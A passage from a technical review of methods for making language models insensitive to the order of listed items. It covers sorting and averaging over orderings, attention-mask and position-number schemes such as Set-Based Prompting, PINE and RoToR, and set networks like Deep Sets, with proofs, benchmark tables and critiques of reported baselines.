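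A better rule is to sort items by a hash, a random-looking code that software computes from the question and the item's text together. The same text always gives the same hash, so the order stays fixed for each question, while the favoured place goes to different items on different questions. Adding a secret key stops sellers from predicting the hash. A small edit to an item can still move it and change the answer, because invariance to order doesn't protect against changes in wording. Average accuracy would also be about the same as for a random order, without the gain that Khan and colleagues found from averaging.

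Developers can get exact invariance from any number of orderings, however few, by sorting the items and then averaging over a fixed set of orderings of the sorted list. This works because the set depends only on which items are present. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) treats full averaging, averaging over an input-dependent subset like this one, and using a single canonical order as cases of one scheme. The table compares the costs of four options.

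| Method | Runs | Orderings guaranteed to give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| An ordering and its reverse | 2 | those 2 |
| Rotations of the order received | 4 | those 4 |
| Every ordering | 24 | all 24 |
| Sort, then one run | 1 | all 24 |
| Sort, then rotations | 4 | all 24 |

Sorting would prevent the changes that still affected 15% to 19% of answers in the rotation test, and it would still take only four runs. The sorting rule would determine which options are next to each other, so the averages could still consistently favour some options.

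Khan and colleagues also found that storing a model's weights with 6 bits each instead of 16 reduced the data the computer reads per run to 39%, without loss of accuracy. Four rotations then required reading as much data as 1.6 ordinary runs, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 72.0%, against 67.4% for one run at full precision. At 4 bits, accuracy fell by 5.6 points for this model and 14.3 for the smaller one, so compressing further to run more orderings was not worthwhile. These results come from simulated compression.

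### Can a model learn to sort for itself?

A model could in principle restore a fixed order internally before answering. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, study a simple version of this task. The network reads a description of a permutation, then the items shuffled by that permutation. It must write the items in their original order into its internal vectors at consecutive token positions. They prove that no network with a causal mask can do this for all possible contents, however many layers it has, unless the items were already in order.

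Suppose the items arrive as C, A, B. The output needs three consecutive positions, and the last three available are those of C, A and B. The first of these must end up holding A, but under the causal mask it can use only the permutation and C. More layers don't help, because each layer has the same mask.

Adding one blank "scratch token" per item after the list of items removes the obstacle, and two layers are then enough. In the first layer, each item copies its original position number from the description of the permutation. In the second layer, scratch token 1 looks up the item with number 1, scratch token 2 looks up the item with number 2, and so on. Every scratch token can attend to all the items because it comes after them. Two layers are also enough without scratch tokens if the network has no causal mask.

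Alur and colleagues trained small networks with ten items to check this. The error was close to zero without the mask and stayed at the level of random guessing with it. The theorem allows a better result with the mask. If the output goes in the final ten positions, position j has access to the first j items. These include the required item with probability j/10, which averages 55% over the ten positions.

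The theorem concerns a simplified transformer with attention but no feed-forward steps, and it assumes a particular input format. It also leaves open whether ordinary training would find the two-layer solutions. More importantly, restoring a fixed order is only one way to become order-invariant. For example, a network can add up numbers without sorting them. The text that follows a list in most prompts could also serve as scratch space, as could the tokens a model writes before it answers. Alur and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains why written reasoning helps, even when the words carry no useful information.

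## Changing the attention mask and position numbers of a trained model

Averaging over orderings takes several runs. Sorting the items takes only one, but the model still favours some places in the prompt over others. A developer can instead change the attention mask and position numbers so that the order of the items can't affect the output. Both are inputs to the transformer, so changing them doesn't require retraining. It does require access to the weights and to the code that runs the model, which customers of an online service usually don't have.

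### Two pulls in opposite directions

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the causal mask favours text far from the question, while rotary encoding favours text close to it. *The Cost of Context* explains the U shape in the same way.

A small example shows why rotary encoding tends to give nearby text higher attention scores. Suppose a query and a key each consist of three arrows of length 1, that matching arrows point the same way before rotation, and that the three values of θ are 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radians. At a distance of k tokens the score is cos(k) + cos(0.1k) + cos(0.01k). It is 3.0 at distance 0, 2.5 at distance 1, 0.7 at distance 10 and 0.6 at distance 100. The score doesn't fall at every step, but the same content tends to score lower when it is further away.

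Under the causal mask, tokens in every later document can attend to the first one. Information from the first document can therefore reach the question both directly and through the vectors of the documents in between, while information from the last document can reach the question only directly.

To separate the effects of the attention mask and the position encoding, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a question with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and blocked attention between documents while leaving the position numbers unchanged. Any remaining preference for a position should come from the encoding, and the difference from the ordinary model should come from the mask. Blocking attention hurt performance most when the answer was in an early document. The remaining preference was generally for late documents, except the last one.

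Their results on RewardBench are less tidy.

| Accuracy on RewardBench, % | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, no attention between answers | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, ordinary | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, no attention between answers | 61.3 | 52.2 |

Without attention between the answers, Llama 3 did 9.5 points better when the better answer came second, closer to the verdict, as the theory predicts. Qwen1.5 7B did 9.1 points better when the better answer came first, contrary to the theory. A preference for an answer's label could be part of the reason, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss the result. The strength and even the direction of the two pulls may therefore differ between models, and an intervention that weakens only one of them could make the bias worse.

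### Parallel Context Windows

The earliest of these methods had a different purpose. Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, wanted to fit more worked examples into a prompt than a model's length limit allowed. Suppose the limit is N tokens, of which the question needs T, leaving C = N − T for examples. Parallel Context Windows places B windows of C tokens each before the question and gives token i the position number

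p(i) = ((i − 1) mod C) + 1 if i ≤ BC, and p(i) = i − (B − 1)C if i > BC.

With two windows of six tokens each (B = 2, C = 6) and a question of two tokens (T = 2), the position numbers run from 1 to 6 in each window, and the question takes 7 and 8. The prompt has 14 tokens, but no position number exceeds the limit of eight. Tokens in a window attend only to earlier tokens in that window, while the question's tokens attend to everything before them. The computation grows in proportion to the number of windows, whereas in ordinary attention it grows with the square of the prompt's length.

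With three windows, accuracy on tasks with more than six labels rose by an average of 8.7 points for the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and 7.1 points for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, Jurassic-1's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 70.9%. With six labels or fewer, most differences were small or not significant. The modified model was given three times as many examples, so the comparison shows the value of more examples but gives little information about any accuracy lost by changing the mask.

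Order invariance is a by-product, and it is only partial. Rearranging whole windows of equal length does not change the output, but the order of the examples inside a window still matters. If 30 examples fill three windows of ten, the output is guaranteed to be the same for all 6 orderings of the windows, but not for other rearrangements of the examples.

The method also has two weaknesses as the number of windows grows. Yoon and colleagues, who proposed RoToR, cite *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) as arguing that the method amounts to combining separate predictions, one for each window. *MateICL* (2025) points out that the question's tokens also attend to one another, and that their share of the attention falls as the context grows. If all tokens had equal scores, a 50-token question would get 4.8% of the attention after one window of 1,000 tokens and 0.5% after ten. This smaller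 share can make it harder for the model to identify the question.

### Set-Based Prompting

Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to achieve invariance directly. The user marks which parts of the prompt form a set. In the paper's example, "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", the items are "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown". Each row of the table shows which tokens one token can attend to under the new mask, with position numbers in brackets.

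| | the (1) | aptly (2) | quick (3) | light (2) | reddy (3) | brown (4) | fox (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aptly (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quick (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| light (2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reddy (3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brown (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fox (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

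Both items start at position 2, right after "the". "Fox" gets position 5, one more than the position of the last token in the longest item. Under the ordinary causal mask, "light", "reddy" and "brown" could also attend to "aptly" and "quick".

To prove invariance, suppose that swapping the two items does not change any token's vector entering a layer. This is true before the first layer, where a token's vector depends only on the word and, in models with absolute encoding, on its position number. The layer then processes three kinds of token.

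1. A token before the set, such as "the", attends only to itself and to earlier tokens outside the set. The swap affects none of these.
2. A token inside an item, such as "reddy", attends to the tokens before the set and to earlier tokens of its own item. As with InvariRank's candidates, their vectors and position numbers are the same after the swap.
3. A token after the set, such as "fox", attends to every token before it. After the swap it meets the same vectors paired with the same position numbers, only listed in a different order. Attention takes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of listing. The position of "fox" is also unchanged, because it depends only on the length of the longest item.

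Each token therefore leaves the layer with the same vector as before, and the same is true at every later layer. The argument works for any number of items and any permutation. Words the model generates count as tokens after the set, so the whole reply has the same probability under every ordering. McIlroy-Young and colleagues state their theorem for a single attention layer, and repeating the argument at each layer extends it to the full network.

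The proof also works with a looser mask that lets every token attend to all tokens with the same or a lower position number. With this mask, "reddy" could attend to "aptly" and "quick" in either order, but it would also attend to another token with its own position number, which never happens in training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues avoided this by blocking attention between items. In their tests on 20 MMLU subjects, changing only the mask reduced the variation between orderings much more than changing only the position numbers. Bito and colleagues later found the same with their reranker.

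### Why option letters break the guarantee

The guarantee applies only to prompts that contain the same set of items. If each letter is part of its item, reversing the four cities in the earlier example replaces "A. Budapest" with "A. Zurich". This changes the set of items, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and a model biased toward the letter A can still change its answer.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore put each option in quotation marks without a letter, and chose the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. This slightly lowered accuracy even for the unmodified models. When they restored the letters on 20 MMLU subjects, accuracy rose in all conditions, including with Set-Based Prompting.

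A developer could keep the letters and the guarantee of order invariance by assigning letters with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order or a hash of the question and the option. Paris would then have the same letter however the user arranged the options. The model would still prefer certain letters, but the user's ordering would no longer affect which options have them.

### What isolating the items does to accuracy

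The tests covered GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On CSQA, the researchers ran each unmodified model on the original and the reversed order. They counted the questions the model got right both times and those it got right at least once. The accuracy of Set-Based Prompting was between these two figures for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3.

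Scoring between a model's worst-case and best-case accuracy across input orders is a low bar. With two orders, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly in each may answer 40% correctly in both and 100% correctly in at least one. A method that scored 45% would fall within that range but be 25 points worse than running the model once.

The test on MMLU is fairer because it compares Set-Based Prompting with the ordinary model's accuracy under each of the 24 orderings. For the Llama 2 models, the method scored within or above the middle half of the 24 results. For Llama 3, it scored as badly as the worst ordering. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 scored almost the same with the method, although the tuned version was better without it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the altered inputs are unlike those used in instruction tuning, but that the model can still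 process them because its earlier training was broader.

To test the order of worked examples, the researchers gave models four labeled examples and asked them to classify financial statements as positive or negative. Three examples had one label, and the fourth, with the other label, came either first or last. With Set-Based Prompting, models often answered more questions correctly than the ordinary model did, even when the ordinary model was credited with every question it got right in at least one of the two orders.

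With ten retrieved documents, isolating every document worked less well than splitting them into a few groups and isolating the groups. But grouping greatly weakens the guarantee that document order won't change the result. With five groups of two, the guarantee covers only the 120 orderings of the groups, out of 3,628,800 orderings of the documents.

### PINE: items that attend to each other

When items can't attend to each other, a model judging two answers, for example, can compare them only in the few tokens that follow. Wang and colleagues' PINE (position-invariant inference) lets every item attend to all the others, including later ones. Within an item, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, which preserves word order.

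This leaves the question of which position numbers the items should have. In training, a token always had a higher number than the tokens it attended to. PINE therefore treats each item as the last one in the list whenever its own tokens are attending. It ranks the other items by how much attention the model would pay them without any position encoding:

s(D₁, D₂) = (1/|D₂|) × Σ a(i, j),

where i runs over the tokens of D₁, j runs over the tokens of D₂, a(i, j) is the attention weight without position encoding, and |D₂| is the number of tokens in D₂. The division stops long items from scoring higher because of their length. Items with higher scores get position numbers closer to D₁. Each token after the list ranks the items in the same way, using its own attention weights.

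Suppose that when the tokens of "Paris" attend to the other cities, "Zurich" scores 0.3, "Heidelberg" 0.2 and "Budapest" 0.1. For those tokens, the order is then Budapest, Heidelberg, Zurich, Paris, regardless of the order the user listed the cities in. The order may be quite different for the tokens of "Zurich".

The proof again goes layer by layer. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on the order of the items, neither do the scores, because the formula doesn't use positions. The ranking, and the position numbers based on it, therefore don't depend on the order either. Each token attends to the same vectors at the same positions in every ordering, so the vectors leaving the layer are also the same. The guarantee requires both changes, in every layer and every attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). The proof assumes that no two scores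 are equal.

### PINE as a judge and with documents

Wang and colleagues report that PINE raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench by 8 to 10 points in most cases, compared with the ordinary model given the two answers in random order.

| Accuracy on reasoning pairs, % | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order, as reported | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
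| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
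| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

The random-order baseline looks wrong. Random ordering puts each pair in one of the two fixed orders, so the accuracy should be close to their average, but for four models it is below both. PINE gains 7.1 points on average over the reported baseline, but 3.6 over the average of the two fixed orders, with almost no gain for Llama 3 8B and a loss of 6.9 for Qwen1.5 72B. On all of RewardBench, using the same average as the baseline reduces the mean gain from 1.7 to 0.8 points. PINE seems to help several models on reasoning pairs, but by about half as much as the paper suggests.

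A judge can instead be run on both orders and the results averaged. With Llama 3 8B, averaging scored 69.0% on reasoning pairs and 65.9% overall, against 73.4% and 66.7% for PINE. With Qwen1.5 7B, it scored 58.2% and 61.3%, against 63.0% and 61.5%. PINE took about twice as long as one ordinary run, so the two methods take about the same time for pairs. PINE's advantage is its better accuracy on reasoning pairs, while averaging works with any model whose probabilities are available.

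Averaging over all orderings is impractical for lists of documents, so PINE is more useful there. On the questions from *Lost in the Middle*, Llama 3 70B with PINE scored 1.2 points higher than the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. PINE also took about eight times as long with 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so a better implementation could reduce this.

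On R-GSM, the set of reordered school word problems, the reported gains from PINE are 12.6 points for Qwen1.5 7B and 5.3 for the 110-billion-parameter version. However, treating a problem's sentences as an unordered set is risky when they describe events in sequence.

### Ties that let the order back in

Yoon and colleagues found that PINE's guarantee often fails in practice because of rounding. Developers often save memory by running models in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 1/32 and 1/16, it can represent only multiples of 1/4096, so scores of 0.0400 and 0.0401 both become 164/4096. Attention weights computed without position encoding lie in a narrow range, so rounding makes many scores equal. In lists of 30 documents, only 17.3 scores were distinct on average.

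If the software leaves tied documents in prompt order, that order affects the position numbers. A fixed rule for breaking ties would remove most of this problem, as with GPT-5.4's tied passage scores. The rankings would still vary widely, because PINE ranks the documents separately for each attending token in each head of each layer.

### RoToR: one order arranged in a circle

RoToR, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces all these rankings with a single one. It sorts the items by a rule that ignores their order in the prompt, for example alphabetically, and arranges the sorted list in a circle. When an item's tokens are attending, the order starts with the next item on the circle and ends with the attending item. The text after the list uses the sorted order. For the four cities, the arrangement is as follows.

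| Tokens that are attending | Order of the cities for these tokens |
|---|---|
| Budapest | Heidelberg, Paris, Zurich, Budapest |
| Heidelberg | Paris, Zurich, Budapest, Heidelberg |
| Paris | Zurich, Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris |
| Zurich | Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris, Zurich |
| Text after the options | Budapest, Heidelberg, Paris, Zurich |

Invariance follows from the argument for PINE. The ranking step is simpler because the order depends only on the texts. Ties occur only between identical texts, and swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged.

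RoToR's circular arrangement also removes most of the extra computation. On 2,655 questions with 30 documents each, PINE took 41,664 seconds and RoToR took 23,569, or 43% less. The reduction was 23% with 10 documents and 10% on MMLU. Yoon and colleagues give no times for the unmodified model. If their timings are comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, RoToR would still take roughly five times as long as the unmodified model on 20 documents.

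### The four methods on one model

Yoon and colleagues ran all four methods on Llama 3.1 8B (2024). The table gives accuracy on the *Lost in the Middle* questions, averaged over several positions of the document containing the answer, and on MMLU, averaged over the 23 reorderings of the options. The documents had titles but no numbers, and the MMLU options kept their letters.

| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in % | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents | Spread over positions, 30 documents | MMLU |
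|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 4.1 | 65.5 |
| Parallel Context Windows | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 56.1 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 1.1 | 63.6 |
| RoToR | 61.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 0.5 | 62.8 |

Set-Based Prompting had exactly the same accuracy at every position, as its proof implies, but lost most of its accuracy as the list grew. PINE and RoToR did better than the ordinary model on documents but worse on MMLU. RoToR's remaining spread of 0.5 points is unexplained, but rounding is a likely cause.

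Parallel Context Windows and Set-Based Prompting isolate items in nearly the same way, so the 24-point gap between them on MMLU is suspicious. For Parallel Context Windows, Yoon and colleagues repeated the question in every window and restricted replies to valid answers, which may explain more of the gap than the masks do. The 31.6% for Set-Based Prompting is also much worse than McIlroy-Young and colleagues' own result for Llama 3, which was no lower than the worst ordering, though their prompts did not label the options with letters.

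Sorting the options and running the ordinary model once would also make the output exactly invariant to their order, and should score about 65.5% on MMLU, higher than all four methods. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues include this baseline. On documents, RoToR clearly beats this baseline for Llama 3.1 8B, and it beats the ordinary model's average by about 3 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. The advantage disappears for older and weaker models. With 30 documents, RoToR with alphabetical sorting scored 44.7% for Qwen1.5 4B, while the ordinary model averaged 47.0%.

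Yoon and colleagues also tried sorting documents by relevance with MonoT5, a small model that scores each document separately. This raised Qwen1.5 4B to about 50.6%. But an unmodified model might gain even more from sorting. Unmodified Qwen1.5 7B scored 73.1% when the answer document was the first of 30, while RoToR with relevance sorting scored about 62.7%. A fair test would give both models the documents in the same sorted order.

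Numbering the documents can completely undo RoToR's guarantee of order invariance. When each document began with a number from 1 to 30, RoToR's accuracy with alphabetical sorting ranged from 56.2% to 64.6% depending on where the answer was, a spread of 8.4 points compared with the ordinary model's 7.2. The sorting rule probably explains much of this, because sorting texts that begin with their place in the list largely restores the list's order. The MMLU options began with letters, so sorting them restores their original order of A, B, C, D. RoToR's MMLU results therefore can't show how an order-invariant model would do, which also limits the evidence for Selective Routing, the system that chooses between RoToR and the ordinary model.

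### What each method gives up

| | Parallel Context Windows | Set-Based Prompting | PINE | RoToR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An item's tokens attend to | earlier tokens in their own window | the text before the set and earlier tokens in the item | the text before the set, all other items and earlier tokens in the item | the same as in PINE |
| Position numbers of the items | shared between windows | shared between items | ranked anew for each attending item or later token, in each layer and head | one fixed circle |
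| Time | grows in proportion to the number of windows | slightly less than an ordinary run | about 2 times an ordinary run for pairs and 8 times for 20 documents | 10% to 43% less than PINE |
| Invariant to | the order of the windows | the order of the items | the order of the items, if no scores tie | the order of the items |

All four methods put a model in conditions that did not occur in its training. In Set-Based Prompting, the change is small for the tokens inside an item, because the model processes them as if the prompt were a short text with one item. The change is larger for the text after the set, because with 30 documents it attends to up to 30 tokens at each position number. In PINE and RoToR, each item is treated as last when the model processes that item's tokens, and as earlier when it processes the tokens of the other items.

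Wang and colleagues' RewardBench results suggest that, for pairs of answers, most of the loss comes from blocking attention between them, and that also giving them the same position numbers adds little. Llama 3 8B scored 61.9% with attention blocked and 61.7% when the answers also shared position numbers. For Qwen1.5 7B, the scores were 56.8% and 55.2%. The balance may be different with 30 documents.

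Yoon and colleagues attribute RoToR's lead over PINE partly to its more regular positions. As evidence, they report perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. On replies to the document questions, it was 6.65 for RoToR and 6.91 for PINE. The difference is small, and lower perplexity doesn't establish that the positions caused the better accuracy.

### Tests on newer models

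The best recent result for isolating items comes from decision models that return a probability for each option without writing text. Liu, Go and colleagues call the method tree attention because the options branch off from a shared question. It uses the same scheme for the mask and position numbers as Set-Based Prompting.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, as an ordinary decision model and then switched on tree attention without further training. The answers no longer depended on the order, which closed the 10.4-point gap between average and worst-order accuracy. Average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, so worst-order accuracy rose by about nine points. The method needs only one run.

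This loss is far smaller than the one Yoon and colleagues measured for Set-Based Prompting, but the tasks differ. A decision model compares one vector for each option with a vector at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't have to write a reply based on a prompt with repeated position numbers. The fine-tuned model had also learned to score options this way. When Liu, Go and colleagues also used tree attention in training, average accuracy did not fall.

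Isolating items from one another reduces accuracy more in models that read both images and text. Cheng and colleagues applied shared positions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B. They traced the models' order sensitivity mainly to the position encoding and the causal mask, with a smaller contribution from numerical precision. One version of their method blocks attention between items, and the other allows it in both directions. Attention between items mattered when they were an image and the question about it, because a model has to relate the two. The first version came close to full invariance, and the second was more accurate in most of the tests that swapped image and question. Both lowered average accuracy.

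To recover the accuracy, Cheng and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another. The unmodified model reads each training question in its original order and assigns probabilities to the options, and the modified model learns to match them. Training changes only a small set of parameters added to the modified model's attention layers. The method requires no answer key, and it requires no shuffled copies of the questions because the mask and position numbers already remove the effect of order.

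Averaged over the test settings, distillation did better than fine-tuning the same modified model on correct answers, by 1.95 to 4.20 points. For the Qwen and InternVL models, it also beat a majority vote over many orderings, both in average accuracy and in the share of questions answered correctly in every order, while using a single run. However, distillation can't give the modified model knowledge that the original lacks, and it passes on any preference the original has for the order in which it was given the training questions. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM also changes the mask and position numbers and relies on training to recover accuracy.

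## Networks built and trained to take sets as input

Set-Based Prompting, PINE and RoToR run an already trained language model under conditions that were absent from its training, which often lowers accuracy. A developer can instead build the symmetry into the network before training, so that the weights adapt to it. Researchers did this for sets of numbers, images and 3D points years before they tried it on language models.

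### Deep Sets

The simplest design applies one function φ to each item separately, adds up the results, and applies a second function ρ to the total:

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)), where the sum runs over the items x in the set X.

*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) applies a neural network φ to each item, sums the results, and passes the sum through a second network ρ, training both networks together. The output is invariant because reordering the items changes only the order of addition, which doesn't affect the sum. This holds for any φ and ρ, so the output remains invariant throughout training.

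For the set {2, 5} and φ(x) = (x, x²), the sums are s = 2 + 5 = 7 and q = 4 + 25 = 29, and they are enough to recover both items. If the items are a and b, then 2ab = 7² − 29 = 20, so (a − b)² = 29 − 20 = 9 and the items differ by 3. The larger one is (7 + 3)/2 = 5. With ρ(s, q) = (s + √(2q − s²))/2, the network therefore returns the larger of any two numbers, although φ is applied to only one number at a time.

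Zaheer and colleagues prove that every invariant function has this form under either of two conditions.

1. The items come from a collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no item appears twice. Let φ give item number c the value 4⁻ᶜ. In base 4, the sum is then a string of zeros and ones that shows which items are present. For example, items 1 and 3 give 0.101. The function ρ can look up the right output for that set.
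2. The function is continuous, and every set contains exactly M numbers between 0 and 1. Let φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xᴹ). The sums of these powers determine the items, just as 7 and 29 did, and both φ and ρ are continuous.

The theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist, but training may not find them. In one experiment, the networks learned to sum lists of at most ten digits and then had to sum lists of up to 100. Deep Sets was much more accurate on the longer lists than recurrent networks, which read the digits one after another.

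The paper also describes equivariant layers, which return one number for each item. An ordinary layer multiplies the list of items by a table of weights and applies a fixed function σ to each result. Zaheer and colleagues prove that the layer is equivariant exactly when all the weights on the table's diagonal are equal and all the other weights are equal. The output for item i is then σ(λxᵢ + γΣxⱼ), so a layer for 20 items has two weights to learn instead of 400.

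### How wide the sum must be

Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) show in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that the first condition is of little practical use. Two nearly identical items can need very different values of φ, but neural networks compute continuous functions, so a small change in input produces only a small change in output. Precision is another obstacle, because a 32-bit total has at most 2³² values, too few for every subset of a pool of more than 32 items to have a different total.

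Wagstaff and colleagues prove that, for continuous φ and ρ, a sum with M components is enough to represent every continuous invariant function on sets of up to M numbers, and that a sum with fewer components cannot represent the maximum. If ρ can compute the largest item of every such set from its sum, then anyone with the sum can find the largest item, subtract its φ, find the largest remaining item in the same way, and continue until they have recovered the whole set. The sum must therefore be different for every set of M numbers, and no continuous function can achieve that with fewer than M components.

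Some functions need far less, such as the mean, which needs only the sum and the count. In an experiment with the median, error fell as the sum grew wider, up to a width roughly proportional to the set's size but smaller than M. Wagstaff and colleagues explain that the networks learned to estimate the median for the kind of data they had seen, which takes less information than computing it exactly.

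*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) extends the limit to approximation. It proves that if the sum is even one number too narrow, the network's worst error on some functions is no smaller than that of always answering zero. For N items with D features each, general results require a width that grows like Nᴰ, but *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) proves that a width proportional to N × D is enough when a continuous function can distinguish the items.

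The 2021 paper also puts Deep Sets in the same family as averaging over orderings. Methods in this family apply an order-sensitive function to every ordered selection of k items, for a chosen k, and average the results.

| Items read together, k | Selections from 20 items | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Deep Sets |
| 2 | 380 | close to attention |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | averaging over all orderings |

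A larger k makes it easier to learn how items affect one another. The paper's example is judging whether ingredients go well together. With k = 1, φ can only rate garlic and vanilla separately, so ρ has to learn from the total that they clash. With k = 2, φ can learn this directly.

### Attention over sets

Attention without position encoding or a causal mask is equivariant, so a network can use it to compare items before combining them. *Set Transformer* (2018) stacks layers of this kind. To produce one output for the whole set, it adds a learned vector, called a seed, that attends to all the items. The result is a weighted average that doesn't depend on their order. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) notes that several seeds give several summaries, which is useful for tasks such as finding clusters.

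Comparing every item with every other takes n² scores for n items. The Set Transformer can reduce this number by using a small number m of learned vectors, called inducing points. The inducing points first attend to all the items, and each item then attends to the inducing points. For 1,000 items and 20 inducing points, this takes 2 × 1,000 × 20 = 40,000 scores instead of a million. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) describes this as reducing the complexity from quadratic to linear in the size of the set. The inducing points collect the same information in every ordering, which preserves the symmetry.

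SetRank, the ranking network from 2020, uses attention of this kind to compare the candidates' vectors and score each one, so a candidate's score can depend on its competitors but not on the order of the list.

These networks receive each item as a vector, as some tabular foundation models do with the rows of a table. A language model instead receives several tokens per item, and their order matters.

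### Set-LLM in four steps

Egressy and Stühmer adapt trained language models to prompts that mix ordinary text with sets, then train the models further. They describe the adaptation in four steps.

1. Remove the position encoding by giving every token position 0.
2. Remove the causal mask from the prompt, so that every prompt token can attend to every other. Tokens of the reply still attend only to the prompt and to earlier reply tokens. The prompt is now a bag of words.
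3. Number the tokens again, but start every item of a set at the same number. If four cities take six tokens in total and the set starts at position 6, "Buda" and "pest" get 6 and 7, and "Paris" gets 6. The text after the set continues at 12, as it would with ordinary numbering.
4. Block attention between tokens that belong to different items of the same set.

The network is already invariant after the third step, but it can't tell some different prompts apart. The paper's example uses two prompts with opposite facts about Paris and London. In a simple version, one prompt contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and the other contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If both items start at position 8, the two prompts contain the same words at the same positions:

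| Position | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Paris, London | Paris, London |
| 9 | is, is | is, is |
| 10 | great, awful | awful, great |

When every token attends to every other, nothing marks which word at position 10 belongs with which city. The network must therefore give both prompts the same reply, even to the question "Which city does the writer prefer?" The fourth step fixes this by letting "great" attend to "Paris" but not "London" in the first prompt, and the reverse in the second.

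Set-LLM isolates items from each other less than Set-Based Prompting does. Under the paper's mask formula, an item's tokens can attend to text after the set, such as the word "Answer" in a multiple-choice question, and that text attends to every item. Information can therefore pass indirectly between items from the second layer on.

Set-LLM removes the causal mask from the prompt, which affects every prompt, including those without a set. Set-Based Prompting leaves prompts without a set unchanged, so it is easier to use without retraining. Egressy and Stühmer call Set-LLM the first permutation-invariant model of its type, although Set-Based Prompting had guaranteed permutation invariance a year earlier.

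### The proof of equivariance

Let P be a permutation matrix that moves whole items of a set and leaves other tokens in place, and let X be the matrix of token vectors entering a layer. Suppose that reordering the items changes X to PX. This is true before the first layer, where a token's vector depends only on its word and, with absolute encoding, its position number.

1. Every token keeps its position number. An item starts at the same number wherever it stands in the list, and the text after the set starts at a number that depends only on the total length.
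2. The attention score between two tokens depends on their vectors and position numbers. The scores therefore move with the tokens, and the table Z becomes PZPᵀ.
3. The mask blocks two tokens only if they belong to different items of one set. Moving whole items doesn't change which tokens share an item, so the mask M becomes PMPᵀ.
4. Softmax runs over the allowed tokens, so the weights A become PAPᵀ. As with plain attention, the output is then the old one with its rows rearranged.

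The other steps in a layer treat each token separately, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The last token of the prompt is outside the set and keeps its position. Its final vector is the same for every ordering of the set, and so are the probabilities of the reply.

Egressy and Stühmer write their proof for absolute position encoding, but all the models they tested use rotary encoding. The second step above applies to both, because a rotary attention score depends on the tokens' vectors and the difference between their position numbers.

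### Experiments with five models

Egressy and Stühmer tested two Gemma models from Google, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and three Llama models from Meta, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They used four benchmarks: PIQA (everyday physical tasks, two options per question), SIQA (social situations, three options), ARC (school science, four options) and CSQA (five options). The options had no letters, and the models replied with an option's text. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark and tested every ordering of the options, except on CSQA, where they tested 24 of the 120 orderings.

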